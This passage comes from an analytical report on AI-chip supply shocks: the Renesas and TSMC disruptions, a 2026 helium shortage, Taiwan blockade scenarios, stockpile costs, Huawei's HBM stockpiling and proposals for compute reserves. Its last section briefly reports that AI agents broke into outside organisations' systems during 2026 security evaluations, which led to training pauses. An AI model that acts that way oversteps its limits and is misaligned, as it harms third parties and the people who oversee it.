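| 2011 Japan earthquake, Renesas plant at Naka | 12 weeks | 29 weeks | about 20 weeks |
| 2021 fire, one production line at Naka | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | about 9 weeks |
| 2024 Taiwan earthquake, TSMC fabs | hours | 3 days | under 2 days, plus scrapped wafers |

The 1999 earthquake disrupted chipmaking in Hsinchu, then the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, mainly by cutting off grid power. When another earthquake struck in April 2024, the power stayed on. TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and found no damage to its EUV machines. It put its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance, roughly half a day's revenue. Better protection explains part of the improvement, but the 2024 earthquake was also farther from most of the fabs, off the east coast. A weaker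 earthquake closer to TSMC's southern fabs in January 2025 cost the company more, about NT$5.3 billion.

Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's microcontrollers for cars, suffered far longer stoppages. Its recovery in 2011 took more than six months, even though other factories did some of the work. Toyota's output in Japan fell by 78% that April, partly because Renesas and other suppliers could not deliver. The 2021 fire burned about 600 square metres, only 5% of the cleanroom on that floor. But smoke contaminated the rest of the cleanroom, and Renesas had to replace more than 20 machines when toolmakers were already busy.

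A similar fire at an AI chip plant would cause a serious but temporary loss. If a fifth of the world's advanced packaging capacity lost nine weeks of output, the industry would produce about 1.1 million fewer H100e at the projected 2026 rate, or 3% of the year's additions. A long blockade would do far more harm, because it would stop all of a region's plants at once.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

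The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, disrupted the supply of helium, an input chipmakers can't replace. Ships almost stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 18 March, Iranian missiles also hit Ras Laffan, the complex that produces most of Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and, as a by-product, its helium.

Fabs use helium mainly to control the temperature of wafers while machines etch patterns into them, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. Qatar had supplied about 30% of the world's helium. Taiwan relied on Qatar even more, with nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports coming from there in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

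In March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that helium shortages would start to be felt within weeks and threatened the supply of AI chips. *Strait of Hormuz blockade threatens AI and chip supply chains* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) estimated that South Korea, which bought 65% of its helium from Qatar, had about six months of stocks. These would have lasted until about September.

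The helium shortage did arrive. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* reported in the autumn that suppliers were rationing helium. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, so the laboratory had to consider which machines to give up. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, kept running even though one of its three suppliers was also rationing its helium.

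Chip output did not fall as predicted. TSMC said in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). In June, Wei blamed tight supply on demand for AI chips, Wang reported. A chemistry professor interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing for lack of helium.

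TSMC's revenue and Broadcom's TPU shipments both kept growing strongly after the war began. This growth supports the company reassurances and one professor's impression, which are weak evidence on their own. The shortage may still have slowed some smaller chipmakers.

Chipmakers probably coped because they use only about a fifth of the world's helium and can pay more than most other buyers. If supply fell from 100 units to 70 and chipmakers still took their 20, the other users would get 50 instead of 80, a cut of 37.5%. This is close to Elliott and Jackson's medium run, in which the scarce input goes to its most valuable uses. American helium exports also rose by 70% after the war began, and went mainly to countries that make chips.

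Gas supply followed a similar path. Qatar had provided almost a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and its exports fell nearly to zero. Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar's Future* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that world supply would fall by 3% over the year, the largest drop on record. By November Qatar's exports had recovered to about half their pre-war level, according to data from the research firm Kpler cited in Soha's *Qatar báo tin vui lớn đến cả thế giới*. Gas prices in Europe and Asia were still twice as high as before the war.

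This mattered for TSMC because Taiwan generates about half its electricity from imported gas. In April, TSMC said the authorities had secured enough LNG to last until at least May and were looking for more (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). It also warned that higher prices for gases and chemicals could reduce its profit margin. Taiwan evidently found enough fuel to keep the fabs running, but at a higher price.

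In late November the strait was still far from normal. About 32 ships a day crossed with American help, compared with an average of 138 for all traffic in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that Qatar expects full restoration of Ras Laffan to take at least three years. Noon Post puts the damage at about 14% of the site's helium capacity and the repair time at up to five years. If the 14% estimate is right, only about 4% of the world's helium supply would still be lost once ships could pass freely.

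### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

AI companies can't make up for a loss of CoWoS packaging or HBM by outbidding other users, as was possible with helium, because they already take over 90% of the world's supply of both. According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), chips in general are hard to stockpile, unlike oil and gas, and switching to a different chip can mean changing software and repeating safety certification.

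TSMC makes nearly all AI chips outside China, most of them in Taiwan. Huawei's Ascend chips, the largest group not dependent on TSMC, were about 6% of the total in 2025. Estimates of Taiwan's share of all advanced chips are lower and depend on the definition. Bloomberg Economics estimated in a 2026 study that Taiwan has 62% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, while Mint reports that TSMC has more than 90% of leading-edge production. The higher figure is more accurate for AI chips.

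Bloomberg Economics modelled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China over the island. These are its estimates of the change in GDP in the first year:

| Economy | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% |
| South Korea | – | −23% |
| Japan | – | −14.7% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| European Union | – | −10.9% |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| World | −5.3% | −9.6% |

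The world's loss in a war comes to about $10.6 trillion. Several assumptions produce these results:

- Both crises last a year. Bloomberg Economics chose this for ease of comparison and considers a few months more plausible for a war.
- Industries that use chips cut output in line with the fall in chip supply. In a blockade, advanced electronics lose 60% and industries that use older chips, such as car making, lose 30%. In a war, the losses outside China are 75% and 65%, partly because China stops exporting its own chips.
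- The United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other in a blockade and stop trading entirely in a war.
- Financial markets also suffer, in a war about as much as after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The second assumption essentially applies Elliott and Jackson's short-run limit for a whole year. Companies would probably find some substitutes in that time, which would reduce the loss. But the American estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and AI-related shares might fall further than they do in the model. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

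The direct loss of chips accounts for only part of the 5.3% fall in world GDP in a blockade. Industries that use chips directly also produce 5.3% of the world's value added. Even if all of them lost 60% of their output, world GDP would fall by only about 3.2%. The other 2.1 percentage points or so would have to come from their suppliers, lost trade and financial markets.

Bloomberg Economics considers a complete blockade and a war unlikely for now, but China could put heavy pressure on the chip industry without either. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario in which China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan and demands that ships stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies away, and most air cargo stops. China promises to let the fabs' own shipments and fuel through, but the rest of Taiwan runs low on food and fuel, and Chinese buyers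 offer to take a controlling stake in TSMC.

In a complete blockade, the fabs could not keep running for long. They need photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals) from Japan, machine parts from the Netherlands and the United States, and imported fuel for their electricity. Stocks of liquefied natural gas cover only about 11 days. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". Finished chips are small enough to fly out, so some might still leave during a partial blockade, but a complete one would empty inventories elsewhere within weeks.

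Recovery would depend mostly on the condition of the factories. Bloomberg Economics expects that idle but intact factories could need months to resume exports after a blockade. If fighting destroyed them, the industry would have to build new ones, and a new factory takes two to three years to produce its first wafers even in normal times. The industry would also need hundreds of new machines from toolmakers that can't meet current demand.

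### What Arizona, Samsung and Intel could replace

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has produced chips in volume since late 2024, using a process from the 5-nanometre family that can make Nvidia's Blackwell. TSMC says only that the whole site can make tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the first fab makes 20,000 to 30,000 a month, that is 6–9% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre output at the end of 2025.

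AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. By that measure, Arizona could have supplied roughly half to three-quarters of the wafers for that year's AI chips if Apple, AMD and its other customers had given up all of theirs. It could now supply a smaller share because AI companies need more wafers and have mostly moved to the 3-nanometre process.

Without packaging, the wafers TSMC makes in Arizona would add almost nothing to the supply of AI chips during a blockade of Taiwan. In December 2026 TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, so AI processors made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan to be made into working chips. TSMC has started early construction of its first packaging plant in Phoenix, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

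| Source outside Taiwan | What it could provide | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 5-nanometre-family wafers | producing now |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | 3-nanometre wafers | third quarter of 2027 |
| Intel's packaging | equal to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month | 2027 |
| Amkor's Arizona plant | packaging for TSMC's customers | early 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries in the United States | interposers | first half of 2028 |
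| TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant | CoWoS | about 2028–2029 |
| Samsung or Intel fabs | redesigned AI chips | up to about five years after the decision |

The date for TSMC's packaging plant is an estimate that assumes two to three years from the start of construction in April 2026. The date for its second fab comes from The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that TSMC is now installing the machines there.

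Samsung and Intel already have advanced fabs, so they could help sooner than a newcomer. But Stratechery notes that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and Wei estimates that the whole switch takes about five. An emergency might shorten this, since designers would accept a slower chip and skip the usual negotiations. They would still have to redesign the chip, make test versions and raise the yield. Companies that already have a design for Samsung, as Tesla does, would have a large advantage.

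Intel's packaging capacity in 2027 would equal only about 11–22% of TSMC's at the end of 2026. Memory is also vulnerable, because most HBM comes from South Korea and the fighting in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario also disrupts Korean ports. If Taiwan were blockaded without fighting, memory makers would have plenty of HBM but few processors to attach it to.

News reports disagree about how much TSMC is investing in the United States. TSMC's own figure is $265 billion, including $100 billion it added in July 2026. President Trump said $365 billion at a ceremony in December, and Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* printed that figure. TSMC confirmed the lower one, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). The higher figure probably counts July's $100 billion twice. Some articles still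 give the earlier total of $165 billion.

The money will pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Most of these will open too late to help in a crisis before 2029. If a blockade began in the next two years or so, one large packaging line outside Taiwan would probably help the supply of AI chips more than several more wafer fabs would.

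### A full stop

If no new AI chips reached buyers after a certain day, the installed base would stop growing. Since the trend is growth of 2.5 times a year, the base would be 60% below trend after 12 months (1 − 1/2.5). If the cutoff came at the end of 2026, when the base is projected to be 53 million H100e, the gap after a year would be about 80 million H100e.

Working compute would hold up better at first, because companies would still have chips to install. If installation takes one quarter, working compute would keep growing for three months after deliveries stopped and rise by about 26%. If installation takes two quarters, working compute would rise by 58% over six months.

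| Time since deliveries stopped | All chips sold | Working compute, one-quarter delay | Working compute, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% below trend | 20% below | on trend |
| 12 months | 60% below | 50% below | 37% below |
| 24 months | 84% below | 80% below | 75% below |

This assumes that data centres can get everything else they need to install the chips, but some of that comes from Taiwan too. For example, almost every server has a small controller chip that lets operators monitor and restart it remotely. The Taiwanese company Aspeed sells roughly 70% of these controllers, and TSMC makes them. Each one costs very little compared with an AI server, but operators can't easily put a new server into service without it.

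A blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all deliveries. If Huawei and other producers kept supplying 6% of planned additions, the stock after a year would be 56% below trend instead of 60%. Almost all of that supply would be in China.

### How fast chips fail

Some existing chips would also break. Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in 2024, in its paper on training the language model Llama 3. On a cluster of 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and faulty HBM caused another 72. Over a full year, that gives:

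(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

This is probably too high as a rate of permanent loss. Operators can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the machine, and new hardware often fails more in its first months. Training a large model also keeps chips under heavy load. The yearly loss would be about 2% if a quarter of the interruptions meant a dead chip, and about 9% if all of them did.

At those rates, failures would add little to the first-year shortfall, leaving the installed base 61–64% below trend instead of 60%. They would matter more over a longer period, especially if operators couldn't move working parts between machines. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and one failure can take the whole server out of use for large training runs.

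| Time since deliveries stopped | Chips still working | Eight-chip servers with no failed chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91–98% | 47–85% |
| 3 years | 75–94% | 10–62% |
| 5 years | 62–90% | 2–45% |

The last column assumes that failures are independent and that nobody swaps parts. In practice, operators would use good chips from broken servers to repair others, as airlines do with parts from grounded aircraft, so the loss would be much closer to the figure in the middle column. They could also run smaller jobs on servers with seven working chips. But both columns assume a constant failure rate, and ageing chips may start to fail faster.

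How long a chip stays in service is mostly an economic choice. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years but can use them for longer. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, was still being rented out in October 2026, and a Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. Owners normally retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so if there were no new chips, they would have little reason to retire any that still worked.

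### Would existing data centres cushion the loss?

One view is that the existing stock of chips would limit the damage. A blockade of Taiwan would not shut down data centres elsewhere, so AI services could keep running at their existing level. In this respect chips are safer than helium or gas, which users consume and must keep replacing. Better software could also get more work from the same chips.

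The opposing view is that the industry depends on growth, so a halt in new chips would hurt immediately. Providers were already sold out in 2026, and customers were waiting for capacity that had not yet opened. AI companies have promised services and planned training runs on the assumption that new chips will arrive, so without them many would be competing for the same compute.

A simple calculation suggests how far the price of computing power could rise, assuming that demand would have grown 2.5-fold in a year at constant prices and that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by about 1%. If supply stopped growing at once, the price would have to rise 2.5-fold within the year to bring demand down to supply. If there were still chips to install, it would rise about 1.6- to 2-fold. Across both cases, an H100 that rented for $2.40 an hour would rent for about $3.80 to $6.

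Much of the price increase would come in the first days, because owners would expect a shortage and refuse to sign long contracts at the old price. The physical shortfall would take months to build up. Customers with long contracts would be protected for a while, and start-ups that rent by the month would suffer first.

Demand might also fall. A war that cut world GDP by almost a tenth would ruin many of the companies that pay for AI services, and a market crash could leave AI developers unable to raise money. But governments would probably want more compute for military and intelligence work. A sharp rise in compute rents is more likely in a blockade, which would do less economic damage than a war.

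Missing spare parts would probably be a smaller problem in the first year. At failure rates of 2–9%, operators that can swap parts would lose a modest share of their compute, and most could manage by dismantling some older servers for parts. The risk is greater for large training clusters, where thousands of chips have to work together, and for cheap parts such as fans and power supplies, which tend to fail at about the same age in every server.

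## What can be stockpiled, and what it costs

A stockpile built before a shock lets a buyer go longer without its supplier. Oil stays useful for decades in underground storage, but AI chips lose value quickly when stored. It therefore often makes more sense to stockpile other parts of the supply chain, or to arrange in advance to take over chips that are already running.

### Inventories, stockpiles and claims

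Working inventory is the stock a company keeps to cover ordinary delays between deliveries. It usually lasts days or weeks, and the company uses and replaces it continually. A strategic stockpile is stock its owner sets aside for an emergency, like the crude oil in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. A reserve of claims is a set of contracts that, in an emergency, let a government or company take over chips other people are using. It adds nothing to total compute, but those people can use the chips until then.

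Chips that buyers have paid for but not yet switched on also give the AI industry an unplanned buffer. Most of them are waiting for installation, a building or power, so owners can't switch them on whenever they want.

### The 2021 inventory survey

Working inventories tend to run down in a shortage, just when companies need them. In September 2021 the US government asked companies about their chip supplies, and more than 150 replied. For the chips buyers found hardest to get, the median stock had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five, according to the US Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*.

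If a plant overseas closed for two or three weeks, a factory with five days' stock would lose 9 to 16 days of output, while one with 40 days' stock would lose none.

The survey is weak evidence about chip stocks in general, and especially about stocks of AI chips. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* reports that the figure covers 160 components that companies had named as the hardest to buy. The figure comes from only 25 chip users, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Most of the scarce chips were older types, such as the microcontrollers used in cars and medical devices.

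Rebuilding these stocks would have made the shortage worse for a time. Going from five days of stock to 40 takes 35 days of extra supply. If every buyer had tried to do this within a year, orders would have been almost 10% higher than use (35 ÷ 365).

### What could go into storage

| Item | Keeps for | What else is needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and other metals | decades | working fabs |
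| Photoresists | roughly 6–12 months | working fabs |
| Liquid helium | weeks | working fabs |
| Unpackaged dies | years, if kept dry | HBM and packaging |
| HBM stacks | years, if kept dry | matching processors and packaging |
| Finished AI chips | years | servers, buildings and power |
| Chipmaking tools | decades, with maintenance | cleanrooms, engineers, spare parts |

The storage times are rough and refer only to physical condition. A die or memory stack that still works can be useless because the chip it was meant for is out of date.

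Stockpiles of raw materials help when the fabs are intact but their suppliers are disrupted, as in the helium shortage of 2026. They would not replace the output lost in a blockade of Taiwan. Stockpiles of dies and HBM could help in a blockade, but only if packaging plants outside Taiwan could join them.

Tools produce new chips every year, whereas a factory can use a die or a memory stack only once. Spare parts are a cheaper precaution, and a single missing part can stop a machine worth many millions of dollars.

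### The cost of holding a finished chip

Keeping a finished chip in a warehouse ties up money. The chip also falls behind newer models, and nobody gets any work from it.

Suppose the chip costs $40,000, roughly the price that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, a late model of the Blackwell generation. At an assumed capital cost of 8% a year, the money tied up in it costs $3,200. Epoch AI also estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 49% a year. After a year, the same money therefore buys 1.49 times as much computing power, and the stored chip is worth only:

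1 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 67% of its original price

The other 33%, about $13,200, is the cost of obsolescence. Adding the capital cost brings the total cost of holding the chip for a year to about $16,400, or 41% of its price. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the improvement is 36–66% a year, which gives a total holding cost of 34–48% of the price.

This is the cost compared with not buying the chip. If the buyer would otherwise have run the chip, the cost is the lost rent. The slightly older B200 rented for $4.95 an hour on the spot market in April 2026, or about $43,000 a year. If half of that paid for the server, building and electricity, the chip itself would have earned about $21,700 a year, or 54% of the $40,000 price.

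Adding the $21,700 to the $16,400 would count much of the loss twice. In a balanced market the two figures would be about equal, because rents would just cover capital costs and obsolescence, but in a shortage the lost use costs more.

Stored chips don't always lose value at the average rate. A stored H100 may well have become more valuable when H100 rents rose in early 2026, but its owner would have gained more by renting it out then.

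Oil is much cheaper to hold. If a barrel costs $80, with capital again costing 8% a year and storage 50 cents a year, then holding it for a year costs $6.90, or about 9% of its price. The stored oil remains as useful as newly bought oil.

| Years in storage | Computing power of a stored chip, compared with what the same money would then buy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 14% |

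A stockpile of chips also shrinks relative to the installed base. If the stockpile equals 5% of the base today and the base keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, its share will fall to 2% after one year and below 1% after two.

Chips do have one advantage over oil, which is that they can work for years after they leave storage.

### When a stockpile pays

Holding a stock is worthwhile if:

p × V > H

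Here p is the yearly probability of the shock, V is the extra value of having the item when the shock comes, and H is the yearly cost of holding it. With the costs above, V has to exceed these multiples of the purchase price:

| Yearly probability of the shock | AI chip | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 20.5 | 4.3 |

If deliveries of new chips stopped completely, rents might rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 times their previous level within a year. A chip whose value rose in proportion to its rent would gain 0.6 to 1.5 times its normal price. Even with a gain of 1.5 times, storing the chip would be profitable only if the yearly probability of such a shock were above 27% (0.41 ÷ 1.5).

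Storing finished AI chips looks like a bad investment for most private buyers. A cutoff of several years would make stored chips more valuable, and a government at war might value compute far above its market price.

The calculation is very different for a cheap part whose absence can idle an expensive machine. Suppose a server's controller chip costs $20 and storing a spare costs $3 a year. Without a working controller, a server with eight $40,000 AI chips would sit idle, at a cost of about $11,000 a month in capital and obsolescence. If the spare would prevent one month of delay, storing it is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it in a given year is at least about 0.03%.

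### Chinese stockpiling before the export controls

Chinese companies had a much better reason to stockpile, because they could see the shock coming. The US government signalled its ban on HBM exports for nine months before imposing it, according to ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. When a shock is almost certain, stockpiling can be worthwhile even if the holding cost is high.

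Chinese companies began by buying finished chips. In 2023 the country's internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's A800s, a model designed to comply with the US export controls of October 2022. The United States banned sales of the A800 to China in October 2023, before most of those chips had arrived. Companies could use the chips they did receive immediately, so this was more early buying than stockpiling.

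Huawei and its suppliers built up much larger stocks of parts and tools. The fullest account is *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025).

| Item | Quantity | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies made by TSMC | over 2.9 million | forecast to run out by about mid-2026 |
| HBM | 13 million stacks | late 2024 to 2026 |
| Chipmaking tools | several years' purchases | still in use |

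Huawei obtained the dies in violation of US export controls. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the HBM stacks directly, including 7 million between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and their enforcement on 31 December.

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the stockpiled dies were enough for 1.45 million chips and the stockpiled memory for about 1.6 million. But SMIC, China's leading foundry, was also making Ascend dies, so memory became the limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have produced nearly 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2025 with enough HBM, but would ship only about 805,000.

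Chinese chipmakers took advantage of differences between countries' export controls to buy tools. Japan and the Netherlands often matched US controls six months later, or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to rush through large orders. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024, mostly for older lithography machines that ASML could still export. Some of these purchases were for ordinary expansion, so it is hard to say how much was stockpiled. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be blacklisted, which did not happen.

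### After the HBM ran out

The foreign HBM lasted somewhat past the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues had expected it to run out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for another 280,000 chips and would use it all during the year. HBM smuggled in during 2025 had added enough memory to the stockpile for about 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, almost twice as many as in 2025:

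| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in during 2026 | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had predicted that China would make enough HBM for 250,000–300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's later figure. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gave a higher figure, about 600,000. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in total unless it got more foreign HBM. Huawei exceeded that total mainly by designing a version of its new Ascend 950 chip that uses slower but more plentiful memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimates are very uncertain.

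The stockpile was also useful only for making more 910Cs, an older design. The stored stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, while the HBM version of the Ascend 950 needs 24-gigabyte stacks.

Prices rose as the HBM ran short. In September Huawei was quoting 20–50% more for that version than two months earlier, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (The Standard). In November *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E, an advanced type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, so the price is only a rough indication.

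Stan also describes how some of the memory gets into China. US rules classify a packaged chip by its processor, so smugglers have HBM attached to processors too weak to be restricted. Workshops in China then heat the packages and remove the memory, and many stacks crack or warp in the process.

CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E in the autumn even though only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

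The HBM stockpile therefore kept Huawei's production going for about two years, but domestic suppliers needed longer to replace it. The stockpiled chipmaking tools may prove more valuable. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, partly with equipment it bought early.

### South Korea's 10,000 GPUs

In February 2025, South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, said the country would secure 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year. Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, compares the plan to governments' reserves of fuel and food.

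It was really a purchase of chips for AI development, and the government linked them to a national computing centre due to open in 2027. It had no plan to keep them idle for an emergency. If it had stored them for two years until the centre opened, they would have lost more than half their value relative to new chips.

The amount was also tiny by world standards. At the rate projected for 2026, the industry adds 10,000 H100e in less than three hours. Still, the government gets some of the benefits of a reserve by owning the chips, since it can reassign them in a crisis without negotiating with a cloud company.

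### Proposals for an American chip reserve

Most proposals for a US semiconductor reserve concern ordinary chips. The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, written after the 2021 shortage, calls for a reserve of up to a month's supply of the most commonly used types, probably under the Defense Department. Civilian industries could also draw on it.

One difficulty is deciding which chips to store, because a circuit board built for a 12-pin microcontroller can't take one with eight pins, even if both could do the job. *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposes that companies first agree on standard versions of basic chips. The government would then promise to buy them for its reserve every year for at least five years, long enough for manufacturers to build new capacity. The plan could fail if companies see their custom designs as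 an advantage, or if different industries need different chips.

These proposals fit the break-even condition fairly well. Basic chips are cheap and stay in use for many years, and Newkirk notes that a shortage of 16-cent microcontrollers stopped car production.

A month's supply of AI chips would be far more expensive. Projected additions for 2026 are about 2.8 million H100e a month. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips average about 3.9 H100e each, so the reserve would need about 700,000 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $28 billion, and holding them would cost more than $11 billion a year. If deliveries stopped completely, the reserve would raise the installed base by only about 5%.

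Buying for a reserve also worsens an existing shortage. If the government bought a month's supply over one year while factories were at full capacity, other buyers would get about 8% fewer new chips, and the reserve would hold chips that companies had wanted to use immediately. Refilling the reserve after an emergency would take chips from other buyers in the same way.

The government could partly answer this objection in two ways, though neither would provide a reserve quickly. It could wait for a slump and buy chips that companies can't sell, as happened with many of Nvidia's H20s in 2025. Or it could sign long contracts that pay for extra capacity, as Newkirk suggests, and fill the reserve only once that capacity exists.

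### Calling on commercial data centres

Instead of storing AI chips, a government could pay companies for the right to take over some of theirs in an emergency. The usual model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the United States set up in 1951. Airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies, and in return they can compete for its peacetime transport business. The government has activated the fleet only three times, for the Gulf War, the Iraq War and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021.

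*The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (Carroll, 2026) proposes a similar system for military AI. The armed forces may suddenly need thousands of chips to retrain a model during a war, but current rules allow classified work to run only in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. Carroll argues that filling those facilities with spare chips would waste money between crises and drive up prices for everyone else. Under her plan, the military could run classified work in commercial data centres under emergency conditions defined in advance. Software would keep the data separate and remove it afterwards.

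A precedent for borrowing computers in a crisis dates from March 2020, when US government agencies, companies and universities took about a week to form a consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers access to supercomputers. NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, proposed a permanent version. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the blueprint cites the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model. The site also lists delays to other scientific projects among the drawbacks of diverting computers.

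A standby contract would probably cost less than storage. Storing a $40,000 chip costs about $16,400 a year. Renting a similar chip for a year at April's spot price would cost $43,000, so a standby contract would be cheaper than storage if its fee were below 38% of the full rent. Unlike a chip in a warehouse, the rented chip also comes with a server, a building and power.

If a contract covers a fixed share of a company's compute, the amount it covers also grows as the company installs newer chips. At the end of 2026, 1% of the compute running in the United States would be about 230,000 to 300,000 H100e.

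The customers who lose their access would suffer most. If data centres were sold out, as they were in 2026, a cloud company couldn't move these customers to other machines. Their contracts would have to allow for interruption, probably in return for a lower price. The government would also have to make sure that two agencies weren't counting on the same chips.

Security is the hardest problem for classified work. Carroll acknowledges that software controls aren't foolproof and that commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. She accepts the risk because retraining a critical model could take days instead of weeks. That may be reasonable for some military models but not for the most sensitive ones, so the armed forces would probably still need some classified data centres of their own. They could run less urgent work there in peacetime and postpone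 it in a crisis.

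## How supply contracts, and how hard it is to restart

Stockpiles and standby contracts help buyers who want more chips than they can get. Supply can also shrink because someone wants fewer chips, for example when a laboratory stops training, a customer cancels, a government closes factories, or a lender refuses to finance the next data centre.

### Four kinds of contraction

An idle chip is installed and working, but its owner isn't using it. A cancelled order is for chips that a factory hasn't made yet. A halted factory keeps its building, tools and staff but produces nothing. Dismantled capacity is harder to get back, because the owner has sold or scrapped the tools and the engineers have found other jobs.

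| Contraction | When compute starts to fall | Time to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | at once | hours to days |
| Cancelled orders | after about 8–16 weeks, if nobody else takes the place | about 4–9 months |
| Halted factory | after about 8–16 weeks | weeks to many months |
| Dismantled factory | after about 8–16 weeks | about 3–5 years |

The delays of 8 to 16 weeks are how long chips already in production take to reach customers. The three to five years in the last row is the usual time to build a chip factory, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). TSMC's figures are similar. The other recovery times are rough, and the nine-month figure comes from Nvidia's experience with the H20.

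A data centre that switches off for a month loses a month of computing. A fab also loses about half its normal output while it recovers, so a one-month stop with a three-month recovery loses two and a half months of output. If the owner dismantles the fab and later has to build a new one, which takes two and a half years to construct and another year and a half to ramp up, the loss is more than three years of output.

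A halted factory also gets harder to restart the longer it stays idle, because its engineers leave, its chemicals expire, and its suppliers find other customers or close.

### The training pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 were a small test of whether less AI training means fewer chips. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

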